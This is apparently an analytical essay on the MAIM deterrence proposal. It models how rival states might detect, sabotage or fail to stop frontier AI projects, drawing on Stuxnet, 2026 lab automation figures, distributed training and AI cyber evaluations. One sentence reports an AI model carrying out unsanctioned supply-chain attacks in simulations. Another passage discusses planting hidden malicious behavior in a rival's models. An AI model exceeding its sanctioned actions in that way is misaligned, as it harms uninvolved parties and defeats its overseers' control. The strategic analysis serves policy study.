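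A rival that spies well may still misjudge what it finds. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence might therefore understand an American project accurately and still not recognize it as a bid for dominance. Delaney adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on its development.

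The leader may also try to mislead rivals. Arnold expects a racing state to understate its progress, and Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would reject MAIM and make its AI projects hard to assess. So far AI companies have mostly advertised their progress, because doing so attracts customers and investors. They would have less reason to if they thought an impressive announcement might provoke an attack.

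Even without deception, a state that accepts being watched takes a risk. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it. Barnett and Scher say mutual sabotage would require security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. A company would find that hard to achieve on purpose, because the weaknesses that let a foreign government look at a model may also let it take the model.

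### A line the leader can approach in small steps

Even a government with excellent sources has to know what it is looking for. Hendrycks's example of a red line, which MIRI quotes, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis doubts that anyone could monitor this line, because he expects progress toward full automation to be smooth, with each new model saving researchers somewhat more time than the last. Wildeford and Delaney also raised this problem of small steps, known as salami slicing.

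Moving the line earlier does not obviously solve the problem. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a line drawn around dangerous research ability would also catch much ordinary commercial development. Even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after the main training run, through further training and "scaffolding", software that helps it use tools and work through long tasks. A model that an inspector cleared at the end of that run might be over the line six months later.

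The baseline game shows why small steps are hard to answer with sabotage. An attempt brings the rival an average loss of 65, including the risk of war, and succeeds 70 percent of the time, so it is worthwhile only against a step that adds at least 93 to the rival's expected loss. If the leader advances in ten steps that each add 10, and the rival considers each step by itself, it won't sabotage any of them. A rival that looks ahead can weigh the whole loss of 100 at the first step, but it then has to be about 93 percent sure that the other steps will follow.

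Milder sabotage gives the rival a better answer. Suppose the rival loses 1 by tampering covertly, and the tampering carries a 1 percent risk of war and works half as often as the baseline attack. The rival's expected loss is then 6, and tampering is worthwhile against any step that adds more than about 17. The leader could still advance in ten small steps without provoking sabotage, but not in five larger ones. The escalation ladder therefore limits how quickly the leader can advance without provoking a response, which is useful even if it does not stop the slicing entirely.

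Hendrycks and Khoja offer three replies to the critics of red lines, one of which concerns speed. Abecassis points out that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for a rival to respond, and Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney also finds this range plausible, but adds that in a very slow takeoff the leader might never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone, which would be a different problem for MAIM.

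Months would probably be enough for an attack, but the rival can't decide to strike until it is confident that a recursion is under way. If a recursion takes six months and the rival needs four to be sure, it has two left to decide and strike. Nobody has yet observed a recursion, so the reply also depends on forecasts. If the reply is right, deterrence is possible, but a rival might still not notice early enough.

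Another reply is that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO territory. Nobody has defined exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where vague standards such as "reasonable" still constrain behavior.

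Vagueness can help, because a leader that knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. But in the military examples, both sides can see the event that might bring a response, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. They just don't know how the other side will react. With AI, the event itself is also uncertain. A leader that cannot predict what its next model will be able to do may cross a rival's line without knowing it, and the rival may not notice. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, since a court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, and its rulings guide later conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits and that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be useless. They want regular talks between states to make the line clearer over time.

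They also reply that if talks fail, early sabotage can serve as the warning. This works best when the leader has just done something unusual, such as starting a large automated research program, and can connect the attack to it. If the leader is running many projects at once, it will learn little from an unexplained datacenter failure about which of them to stop, even if it correctly suspects sabotage. An accompanying private message would help, but it would reveal who was responsible.

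Abecassis would prefer a much earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. These are easier to see than the degree of automation in a laboratory, but the leader would have to give up much more to respect such a line. If the leader loses 20 in benefits from AI by respecting it, the rival must catch 88 percent of violations to deter the leader, compared with 73 percent if the leader loses nothing. The earlier line is therefore better only if violations are enough easier to see to make up the difference, which may well be true for large datacenters because they are hard to hide at present.

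### What a rival would have seen in 2026

In September 2026, two leading American AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced an index of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

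According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At any one time, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform.

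On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* reports that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

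If a rival government had adopted a red line on AI research at the start of the year, the date on which an American company crossed it would depend on how the line was worded.

| Possible red line | Had a company crossed it by mid-September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of AI agents work on AI research and engineering | Yes, at Anthropic, by August at the latest |
| AI does large parts of most research work | Yes, at Anthropic, by August at the latest |
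| AI can do research tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Yes, at OpenAI, by September 6 at the latest, on its own measurements |
| AI leads most research work | No, Anthropic reported 26 percent |
| AI does research with no human involvement | No, not in any area that Anthropic measured |

Neither company had reported crossing the line under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition of a recursion. The line therefore has some meaning, since a rival that followed it strictly would have refrained from sabotage.

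But the fleet of thousands in Hendrycks's example already existed, and only full automation was missing. That is much harder to check from outside. Anthropic measured how much of its work was automated by going through Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work has its own risks. A foreign intelligence service would need to obtain similar records from several companies and find a way to compare them.

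A rival watching a company's datacenters might not notice a sharp change in its AI work from their power consumption. When OpenAI became worried about the hacking abilities of its Astra models, it cut the number of chips working on them by 59.2 percent in one week, but KultureGeek reports that much of that computing power went to other models. Public tests of AI systems are also a poor guide, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

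A leader could also gain much of what a rival fears without crossing the line. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research and people only supervised, the work would still not be fully autonomous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. If it can, the recursion line fails the first condition on MIRI's checklist, that the leader cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.

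The uncertainty remains even with better access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence inside the company. They found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about what it meant. A foreign government working from stolen documents would be unlikely to have done better. It could probably have learned that automation was increasing quickly, but it would have had trouble identifying the month in which the project became unacceptable.

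### When an alarm is probably false

A rival that cannot judge a project well will sometimes mistake it for a bid for dominance. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The baseline game left out such mistakes.

To add false alarms, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the leader makes a bid in a given period. The rival's intelligence service still detects 80 percent of real bids, but it also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the periods without a bid. In 1,000 periods, the leader would make 50 bids, and 40 of them would set off an alarm. The 950 periods without a bid would produce another 95 alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be real.

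Sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 65 on average whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents an average loss of 70 if the alarm is real. The rival therefore must be about 93 percent (65/70) sure of a bid before it attacks. With only 30 percent of alarms real, it does nothing, and the leader can race without fear of sabotage.

A more frightened rival would act on weaker evidence. If its loss from the leader's success, L, were more than about 313 instead of 100, sabotage would be worthwhile even with only a 30 percent chance that the leader was racing. About 70 percent of attacks made at those odds would hit a state that was not racing. A state that sees the other side's dominance as close to national extinction might accept this, so poor intelligence combined with extreme fear is especially dangerous.

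Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make mistaken attacks more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. States would have the same fears and poor intelligence without the proposal, and MAIM at least recommends inspection and milder first responses. This is a fair defense of the recommendations, but it does not support the claim that sabotage threats deter. If the leader may be attacked whether or not it crosses the line, it has less reason to hold back, whatever causes the mistakes.

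Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. That danger seems smaller here than with nuclear weapons. Destroying a rival's datacenters does not stop its hackers or missiles from reaching the attacker's datacenters, so attacking first provides little protection against sabotage. The more likely danger is that a state expecting an attack will speed up its project to finish before the attack comes.

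### Why perfect deterrence undoes itself

The 5 percent chance of a bid was an assumption, but the leader's decision to race depends on what it expects the rival to do. Suppose the threat works so well that the leader never races. Every alarm is then false, and a rival that understands this should ignore them all, which lets the leader race safely. But if the leader always races, every alarm is real, the rival attacks, and the leader would have done better to hold back. With the baseline numbers and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always do better by switching.

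The equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each side must leave the other indifferent between its two options. The rival is indifferent when an alarm is 93 percent likely to be real, which happens if the leader races about 62 percent of the time. False alarms now expose the leader to war even when it holds back. If the rival answers a share r of its alarms, racing is worth 95 − 104r to the leader and holding back is worth −6r. The two are equal when r is 95/98, so the rival answers about 97 percent of alarms.

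The percentages are better read as how unsure each side has to be about the other, since governments do not choose at random. The outcome is bad, with the leader achieving dominance about 28 percent of the time, the rival attempting sabotage in just over half of all periods, and a chance of war of about 6 percent per period. The rival's expected loss is 62, less than the 100 it would lose without any threat but far more than the zero it would lose under the perfect deterrence of the baseline game.

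This result depends heavily on the quality of intelligence, but detecting more bids is not always better. An intelligence service can usually catch more bids by accepting weaker evidence, which also produces more false alarms.

| Type of intelligence service | Real bids detected | False-alarm rate | How often the leader races | How often the rival answers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 10% | 62% | 97% |
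| Quick to raise the alarm | 95% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Slow to raise the alarm | 60% | 1% | Always | Always |
| Same detection, better judgment | 80% | 1% | 14% | 92% |

An intelligence service that raises the alarm quickly makes its warnings less believable. One that raises it slowly misses so many bids for dominance that racing is still worthwhile, even though the rival acts on every alarm. Deterrence improves only when the service gets better at telling real bids from ordinary projects, so judging how dangerous a project is matters as much as detecting it.

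In this version of the game, a more fearful rival deters more bids, but a larger share of its attacks are mistaken. If L is about 313, the leader races only 5 percent of the time in equilibrium, because the rival will act on much weaker evidence. But about 70 percent of the rival's attacks then hit a state that is holding back, compared with 7 percent when L is 100.

A rival could escape the mixed equilibrium by committing in advance to attack after every alarm. With L back at 100, the leader then expects −9 from racing and −6 from holding back, so it holds back. The rival loses an average of 6.5 per period, because one innocent period in ten produces a false alarm and it attacks anyway, but this is much less than the 62 it would otherwise lose. However, the rival has to keep attacking a state it believes is innocent. The chance of war is 1.2 percent per period, or about 11 percent over ten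 periods. Even this commitment fails if more than 15 percent of innocent periods produce an alarm, because the leader then does no better by holding back than by racing.

Repeated play can partly replace a formal commitment. A rival that ignores an alarm saves 65 immediately, but if the leader stops believing the threat as a result, the rival's expected loss rises from 6.5 to 62 in each later period. If all periods are alike, a rival that expects at least two more does better by answering alarms. This assumes that the leader finds out when the rival ignores an alarm, but it usually would not, because it cannot see the rival's intelligence reports. Repetition also does little to restrain a leader that expects to win, because no further periods would follow a successful bid.

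### Using threats to obtain information

More accurate intelligence would help in every version of the game, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand it. MIRI objects that this is circular. If a state cannot see the line, it cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing it, so it cannot use that threat to obtain the transparency it needs. Abecassis thinks a state could get around this only by threatening AI projects that are not dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI. Other states would have reason to resist such threats as blackmail, and information obtained this way would need careful checking.

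Threats can work with imperfect information, so the circle is not always closed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with each country's own spying and grow into international verification. In the game, a leader that holds back under a fully committed rival loses 6 per period to false alarms, so it would gain from any inspection that cleared it and set it back by less than 6. The rival would be better off by up to 6.5. Both therefore have a reason to agree to inspection even if the leader has no plan to race. But this works only if the rival's intelligence is already reasonably good. If the false-alarm rate is above 15 percent, the leader races anyway, and an inspection would not clear it. Abecassis's objection is therefore strongest where states start out knowing very little about each other.

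Of the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, location checks would show where the computing power was, while datacenter inspections might show what it was doing. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which is closer to what a rival would need to judge how far research had become automated. But METR reported in its November assessment that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The company would have even more reason to keep such evidence from inspectors working for a rival state.

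## Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

In the baseline game, a rival that detects a bid in time and attacks has a 70 percent chance of ending the project for good. A real attack is more likely to delay the project by weeks, months or years. How much the delay hurts the bid for dominance depends on how far ahead the leader was and how its rival uses the time. The most favorable case for MAIM is a project that has not yet dispersed or hardened its datacenters in response to the threat, because sabotage should damage it most.

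### Why sabotage might be easy

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a destabilizing AI project could be sabotaged with "relative ease" because AI projects have concentrated hardware, lax laboratory security and fragile supply chains.

Nobody can currently defend above-ground datacenters against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also think developers would struggle to recognize tampering with training, because training involves chance and its results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a leader would need a lot of time and effort to protect itself against all these attacks, which would make it less competitive.

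The damage would not be permanent. A datacenter that loses power can restart once the operator restores it. A blockade of new chips slows expansion, but the chips already installed keep working. Combining methods would probably cause the longest delays, since a project that had lost its chips and couldn't buy replacements might be unable to resume work until the blockade ended. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the likely result as a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence."

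### How developers could recover

Abecassis argued in his essay for MIRI that tampering with training would achieve little. Developers track a model's performance closely during its main training run, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end. They could then return to the last copy saved before the damage. If tampering began on day 40 of a 100-day run, they would lose about ten days if they noticed on day 50, and 60 if they noticed only when the run was over. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon developers would notice, and neither side's argument rests on a known attack on a frontier training run.

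Delaney suggests that China could also plant hidden malicious behavior in American models, or merely say that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust its own AI for military purposes, which would make dominance harder to achieve even if the project finished on schedule. Going back to a saved copy doesn't solve this if nobody knows when the tampering began. Because a false claim would be easy to make, the United States might dismiss it unless China could show that it had gained access to the project.

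Attacks that destroy hardware may not reach enough of it. Abecassis points out that a country's AI chips vary in design and belong to several organizations. He expects operators to discover a cyberattack and stop it before it reaches most of the chips, if necessary by switching off the power. His main precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that interfered with industrial equipment and probably damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, as a model for covert sabotage. Bombs and missiles, too, would have trouble reaching enough chips.

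### What Stuxnet achieved

Abecassis says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Centrifuges are the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. They found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the plant had at most 8,692 installed. This is about 11.5 percent, so Abecassis's figure is about right as a share of the whole plant.

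The damage from Stuxnet was greater as a share of the centrifuges it could reach than as a share of all those at Natanz. It worked by changing the speed of spinning centrifuges, and in November 2009 a third of the plant's centrifuges were not yet running. About 5,900 probably were, so damage to 1,000 would have affected 17 percent of them. The damage was also concentrated in one of the plant's three units, where Iran had disconnected 11 of 18 groups of centrifuges by the end of January 2010. The true share may be higher than 17 percent because, as Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* points out, nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's control systems Stuxnet infected. Langner adds that the problems at Natanz could in theory have had another cause.

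The number of broken machines is a poor measure of delay. Iran's centrifuges often failed on their own, at a rate of up to 10 percent a year, so Stuxnet may have caused about a year's worth of ordinary failures within a few months. The plant was designed so that broken centrifuges could be replaced quickly. Albright and colleagues found that its output of enriched uranium rose over the same months and then stayed at the higher level, though far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. In a 2011 follow-up, *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond found that output had risen again, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it.

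Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, set back Iran's nuclear program at all. Even Albright and colleagues, who considered its effect significant, thought it had slowed the program without stopping it, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thought Iran might even have gained from the episode. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

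Stuxnet may have done limited damage on purpose. An earlier version interfered with only six of the 18 centrifuge groups in a unit, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that greater damage might have made the operators suspicious. Natanz is therefore weak evidence about how much a state could destroy if it did not mind being noticed. It is better evidence about covert sabotage, which has to limit its damage to avoid detection. This matters because Hendrycks expects the milder steps of the escalation ladder to be enough.

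A loss on the scale of Natanz would not stop an AI project. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a datacenter's chips and the rest kept working, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. An attack on the power supply could stop every chip at once, but only until the operator restored power. Saboteurs who want a longer delay may have to attack repeatedly, as they did at Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a later explosion and fire that destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, followed by another explosion and a blackout.

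### Comparing the delay with the lead

Delaney counts maiming attacks as effective if they delay American AI development by at least six months. A fixed threshold makes his forecast easier to check, but a six-month delay would erase only a short lead.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, each successful attack delays it by three months, and the rival's own project continues at its usual pace. The rival needs two successes to catch up. If it makes three attempts, each with a 70 percent chance of success, it has a 44.1 percent chance of succeeding exactly twice and a 34.3 percent chance of succeeding all three times, so its chance of eliminating the lead is about 78 percent. The table shows how much this result depends on the size of the lead and each attack's chance of success.

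| Leader's lead | Successes needed | Chance of cancelling the lead if each of three attempts succeeds 70% of the time | Same, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 97% | 88% |
| 6 months | 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 9 months | 3 | 34% | 13% |
| 12 months | 4 | 0% | 0% |

These odds overstate the rival's chances, because they assume that the leader learns nothing from the first attack, whereas a company that has found one intruder will look for others. The rival also needs its own AI project that can use the delay to catch up. Russia, which Delaney thinks cannot otherwise compete in AI, could delay American dominance but could not catch up, so it would have to keep attacking for as long as the United States kept trying.

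Repeated attacks also raise the risk of war. At the baseline risk of 12 percent per attempt, three attempts have a 32 percent chance of starting a war. The rival's expected loss is then 159, more than the 100 it would lose by letting the leader win. A rival that had to decide on all three attempts together would gain from them only if each carried a risk of war below about 4.4 percent. This favors mild, covert sabotage, which is also the kind least likely to delay the leader by three months. At the other extreme, Delaney thinks a few nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere could set AI development back by years, but few attacks would be more likely to start a war.

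The leader can also sabotage the rival. If each side succeeds twice, both lose six months and the leader keeps its original lead. If each makes three attempts with a 70 percent chance of success per attempt, the rival's chance of at least catching up falls from 78 percent to about 9 percent.

Abecassis has seen similar exchanges in tabletop exercises, in which participants act as governments in an imagined crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet come across a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes could halt AI development. He calls this "obviously a limited sample" and does not say how many sessions it covers. The results also depend on how much damage someone decides an imaginary attack does to an imaginary datacenter.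 If the organizers assume that sabotage only slows a project, the exercise will produce a slowdown. The exercises may be slightly better evidence about how people choose to act. Participants who suffered sabotage usually kept going, but they were not risking a real war.

A mutual slowdown could even help the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage halves the speed of both projects, the rival would need twelve months to reach the leader's current position. The leader would then have twice as long to use whatever advantage it already has.

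### What happens to the baseline game

In the baseline game, an attack succeeds only if it denies the leader its prize. If the leader recovers in time to win, the attack counts as a failure, however much damage it did. Suppose 70 percent of attacks do serious damage, but the leader still wins after two in seven of these. The chance of success, s, is then 0.5 instead of 0.7.

The rival now stops only 40 percent of bids (0.8 × 0.5). The leader can expect 60 from the prize, and holds back if this is less than 5 + 400w, where w is the risk of war. That requires w to be above 13.75 percent. But an attack now saves the rival only 50 on average, and the rival will attack only if this is more than 5 + 500w, which requires w to be below 9 percent. No level of war risk meets both conditions, so the threat cannot deter. Better intelligence would not solve the problem, because even if the rival detected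 every bid, w would have to be both above and below 9 percent.

With detection at 80 percent, deterrence in this game is possible only if s is above about 62 percent, and the baseline value of 70 percent is not far above that. If the leader recovers in time from more than about 12 percent of the attacks that do serious damage, the threat stops working.

### AI as a tool of sabotage

AI might make sabotage more likely to succeed by improving cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked AI's ability to carry out such attacks since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* judged Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, to be a step up from earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos was the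 first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, and it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

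But the success rates are not estimates of *s*, because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could seriously attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, describing it as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

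These results make it more plausible that a state could break into a rival's AI company. To sabotage a project, though, the attacker must also do damage that the company can't quickly find and undo, despite the efforts of its security staff. Neither the AISI simulations nor the "Critical" designation includes an estimate of how many months of work an AI developer would lose.

A state that left the attack to an AI might also have trouble limiting it. AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts, so they can easily affect others who rely on them. Stuxnet, too, spread far beyond its intended targets. A rival that meant to send a limited warning could damage hospitals or banks, which would raise the risk of war without delaying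 the leader any further.

The same abilities help defenders. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest. AISI found that Mythos did better as its testers paid for more computing power, so Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in their own systems than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If he is right, the leader has an advantage, because it probably has better models and may well have more computing power to run them. Defense would take some of that computing power, which would slow the leader's project a little even if nobody attacked.

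## What happens when projects are spread out, hidden or hardened

A leader that takes the threat of sabotage seriously will prepare for it. It can spread training across several sites, hide the sites, or build them to withstand attack. Wildeford and Delaney think any of these could make sabotage less reliable. In the baseline game, an attack has a 70 percent chance of stopping the project (*s*), and deterrence fails if that chance falls below about 62 percent, so even modestly effective preparations could be enough to defeat deterrence.

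### How concentrated frontier AI is now

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, first for November 2026. The site can power about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

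Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the leading companies also use several sites each. In late May 2026, Epoch's data included five operating datacenters that OpenAI used. Together they had the capacity of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and Abilene, the largest, had about 30 percent of the total. OpenAI shares some of these sites with Microsoft, so its own capacity is smaller and may be divided differently among them.

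As MAIM's defenders say, a handful of sites hold much of the computing power at the frontier. But destroying the largest site would still leave most of a company's capacity intact. Even a single site may be hard to destroy completely, because its buildings can be kilometers apart. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one datacenter, usually when they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

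### Training one model in several places

Having five datacenters protects a training run only if the run can use all five and continue when some of them fail. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips share their results after each small step and wait for one another before starting the next. They therefore need extremely fast connections, and one broken chip can hold up the rest.

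Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for, say, 30 steps before sharing results. The sites then average the changes to their copies, use the average to update the shared model, and all continue from there. Sharing results every 30 steps instead of after every step cuts the data they exchange by a factor of 30, and compression cuts it further.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Groups of chips in different places contributed over ordinary internet connections, with about 17 groups taking part in each round on average. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so communication took up only 5.5 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for INTELLECT-1,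 an earlier model with 10 billion parameters. On standard tests, the larger model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way in 2023, though the two were trained on different data.

The method also works well when part of the system fails. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers divided the chips into eight groups that did not have to wait for each other. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every half a minute. The system spent 88 percent of its available time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop broken chips. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion parameters, were about as good as conventionally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result for a 12-billion-parameter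 model trained across four regions of the United States.

An extremely dispersed project would have no building worth bombing. For example, *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. The machines' owners joined and left throughout the run.

All of these runs were tiny by frontier standards. Lidin and colleagues expected each group to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and combined at most 20 groups in a round, so a full round used about 160 chips, or somewhat more because some groups were larger. That is on the order of a thousandth of the largest datacenter's capacity. Nobody has shown publicly that the methods work at the frontier. A government-backed leader would have an easier task in one respect, though, because it would link a few large datacenters with fast private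 cables instead of linking hundreds of volunteers. The Google researchers also found that their method performed better relative to conventional training as models grew.

An intelligence recursion may be easier to spread out than a training run, because copies of a finished model doing research need to communicate far less than chips training a model do.

### When more sites make a project safer

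Suppose a leader has five sites of equal size and a rival attacks them all at once. Each attack has a 0.7 probability of disabling its site, and the outcomes are independent. The leader continues with whatever sites survive, and its speed is proportional to their number. If the project had six months of work left before the attack, it would now need 10 months with three sites or 15 with two.

The number of sites the leader needs therefore depends on how much delay it can accept. A leader six months ahead of its rival can accept a delay of four months but not nine, so it needs three of its five sites to keep working. The attack has an 84 percent chance of stopping it by disabling at least three sites. The chance of disabling exactly three is 31 percent, exactly four 36 percent, and all five 17 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, and for sites that the rival can disable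 only 40 percent of the time.

| Sites the project needs | Delay with only that many | Chance of stopping it at 70% per site | Chance of stopping it at 40% per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 99.8% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 97% | 66% |
| 3 | 4 months | 84% | 32% |
| 2 | 9 months | 53% | 9% |
| 1 | 24 months | 17% | 1% |

Spreading out can therefore make the leader's position worse. The attack stops a project at a single site 70 percent of the time, but it stops one that needs three of its five sites 84 percent of the time. Adding more sites doesn't help if the project still needs the same share of them. If it needs 12 of 20 sites, the attack stops it 99.5 percent of the time. On average 30 percent of sites survive, and the more sites there are, the closer the surviving share is likely to be to that average. Dispersal protects a project that can manage with fewer than 30 percent of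 its sites, or one with so few sites that enough may survive by chance.

The size of the lead therefore matters. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap were still that size, five ordinary sites would give an American project little protection. A leader with a one-year lead would still be ahead after the nine-month delay and would need only two sites, so the attack would stop it 53 percent of the time.

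In the baseline game, 53 percent is too low for deterrence to work. With *s* at 0.53, the threat deters the leader only if the risk of war is above about 13.2 percent, but the rival is willing to attack only if the risk is below about 9.6 percent. At the baseline risk of 12 percent, a rival that detected the bid would expect to lose 112 by attacking and 100 by doing nothing, so it would do nothing and the leader would race. Deterrence is easier if the project needs three sites. It then works at any risk of war between about 7 and 16 percent, compared with 9.75 to 13 percent for the baseline's single site.

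So far the five attacks have counted as one campaign with a single risk of war. If each attack carried its own 12 percent risk, the total chance of war would be 47 percent, which no rival in the game would accept. To threaten a project that needs three sites, the rival would have to keep the risk below about 3.4 percent per attack. Having five sites may protect the leader mainly by forcing its rival to attack on a larger scale, even if the attack would probably work.

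### Shared weak points

The calculation also assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Real sites often share software and suppliers, so a single flaw could disable them all together. Lidin and colleagues' groups were far apart, but they all exchanged results through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Google's eight groups sent their updates to a central synchronizer, and one piece of software, Pathways, managed the whole system. If the synchronizer failed, the groups could keep training but could no longer combine their progress. Hendrycks and colleagues list the software that handles faulty chips as a possible target for sabotage, and a dispersed project depends heavily on such software.

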